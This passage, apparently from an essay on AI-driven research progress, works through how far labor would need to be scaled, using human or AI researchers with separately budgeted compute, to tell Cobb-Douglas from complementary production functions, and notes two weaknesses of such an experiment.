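A useful experiment would have to vary labor a lot. If labor and compute have equal weights, ten times the labor would speed up progress 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.4-fold if the two are complements with r at −0.4, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy test. With a hundred times the labor, the speedups would be tenfold and about fourfold. Hiring a hundred times as many people is impractical, but running a hundred times as many AI researchers may not be. Their chips would have to come from a separate budget, so that adding researchers didn't leave less compute for experiments.

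Even a well-run experiment would have two weaknesses. Someone would still have to pay for a frontier-scale training run to find out whether the winning methods work at the frontier. And a team that loses most of its chips for three months may do worse than one that has had years to adapt to having few.
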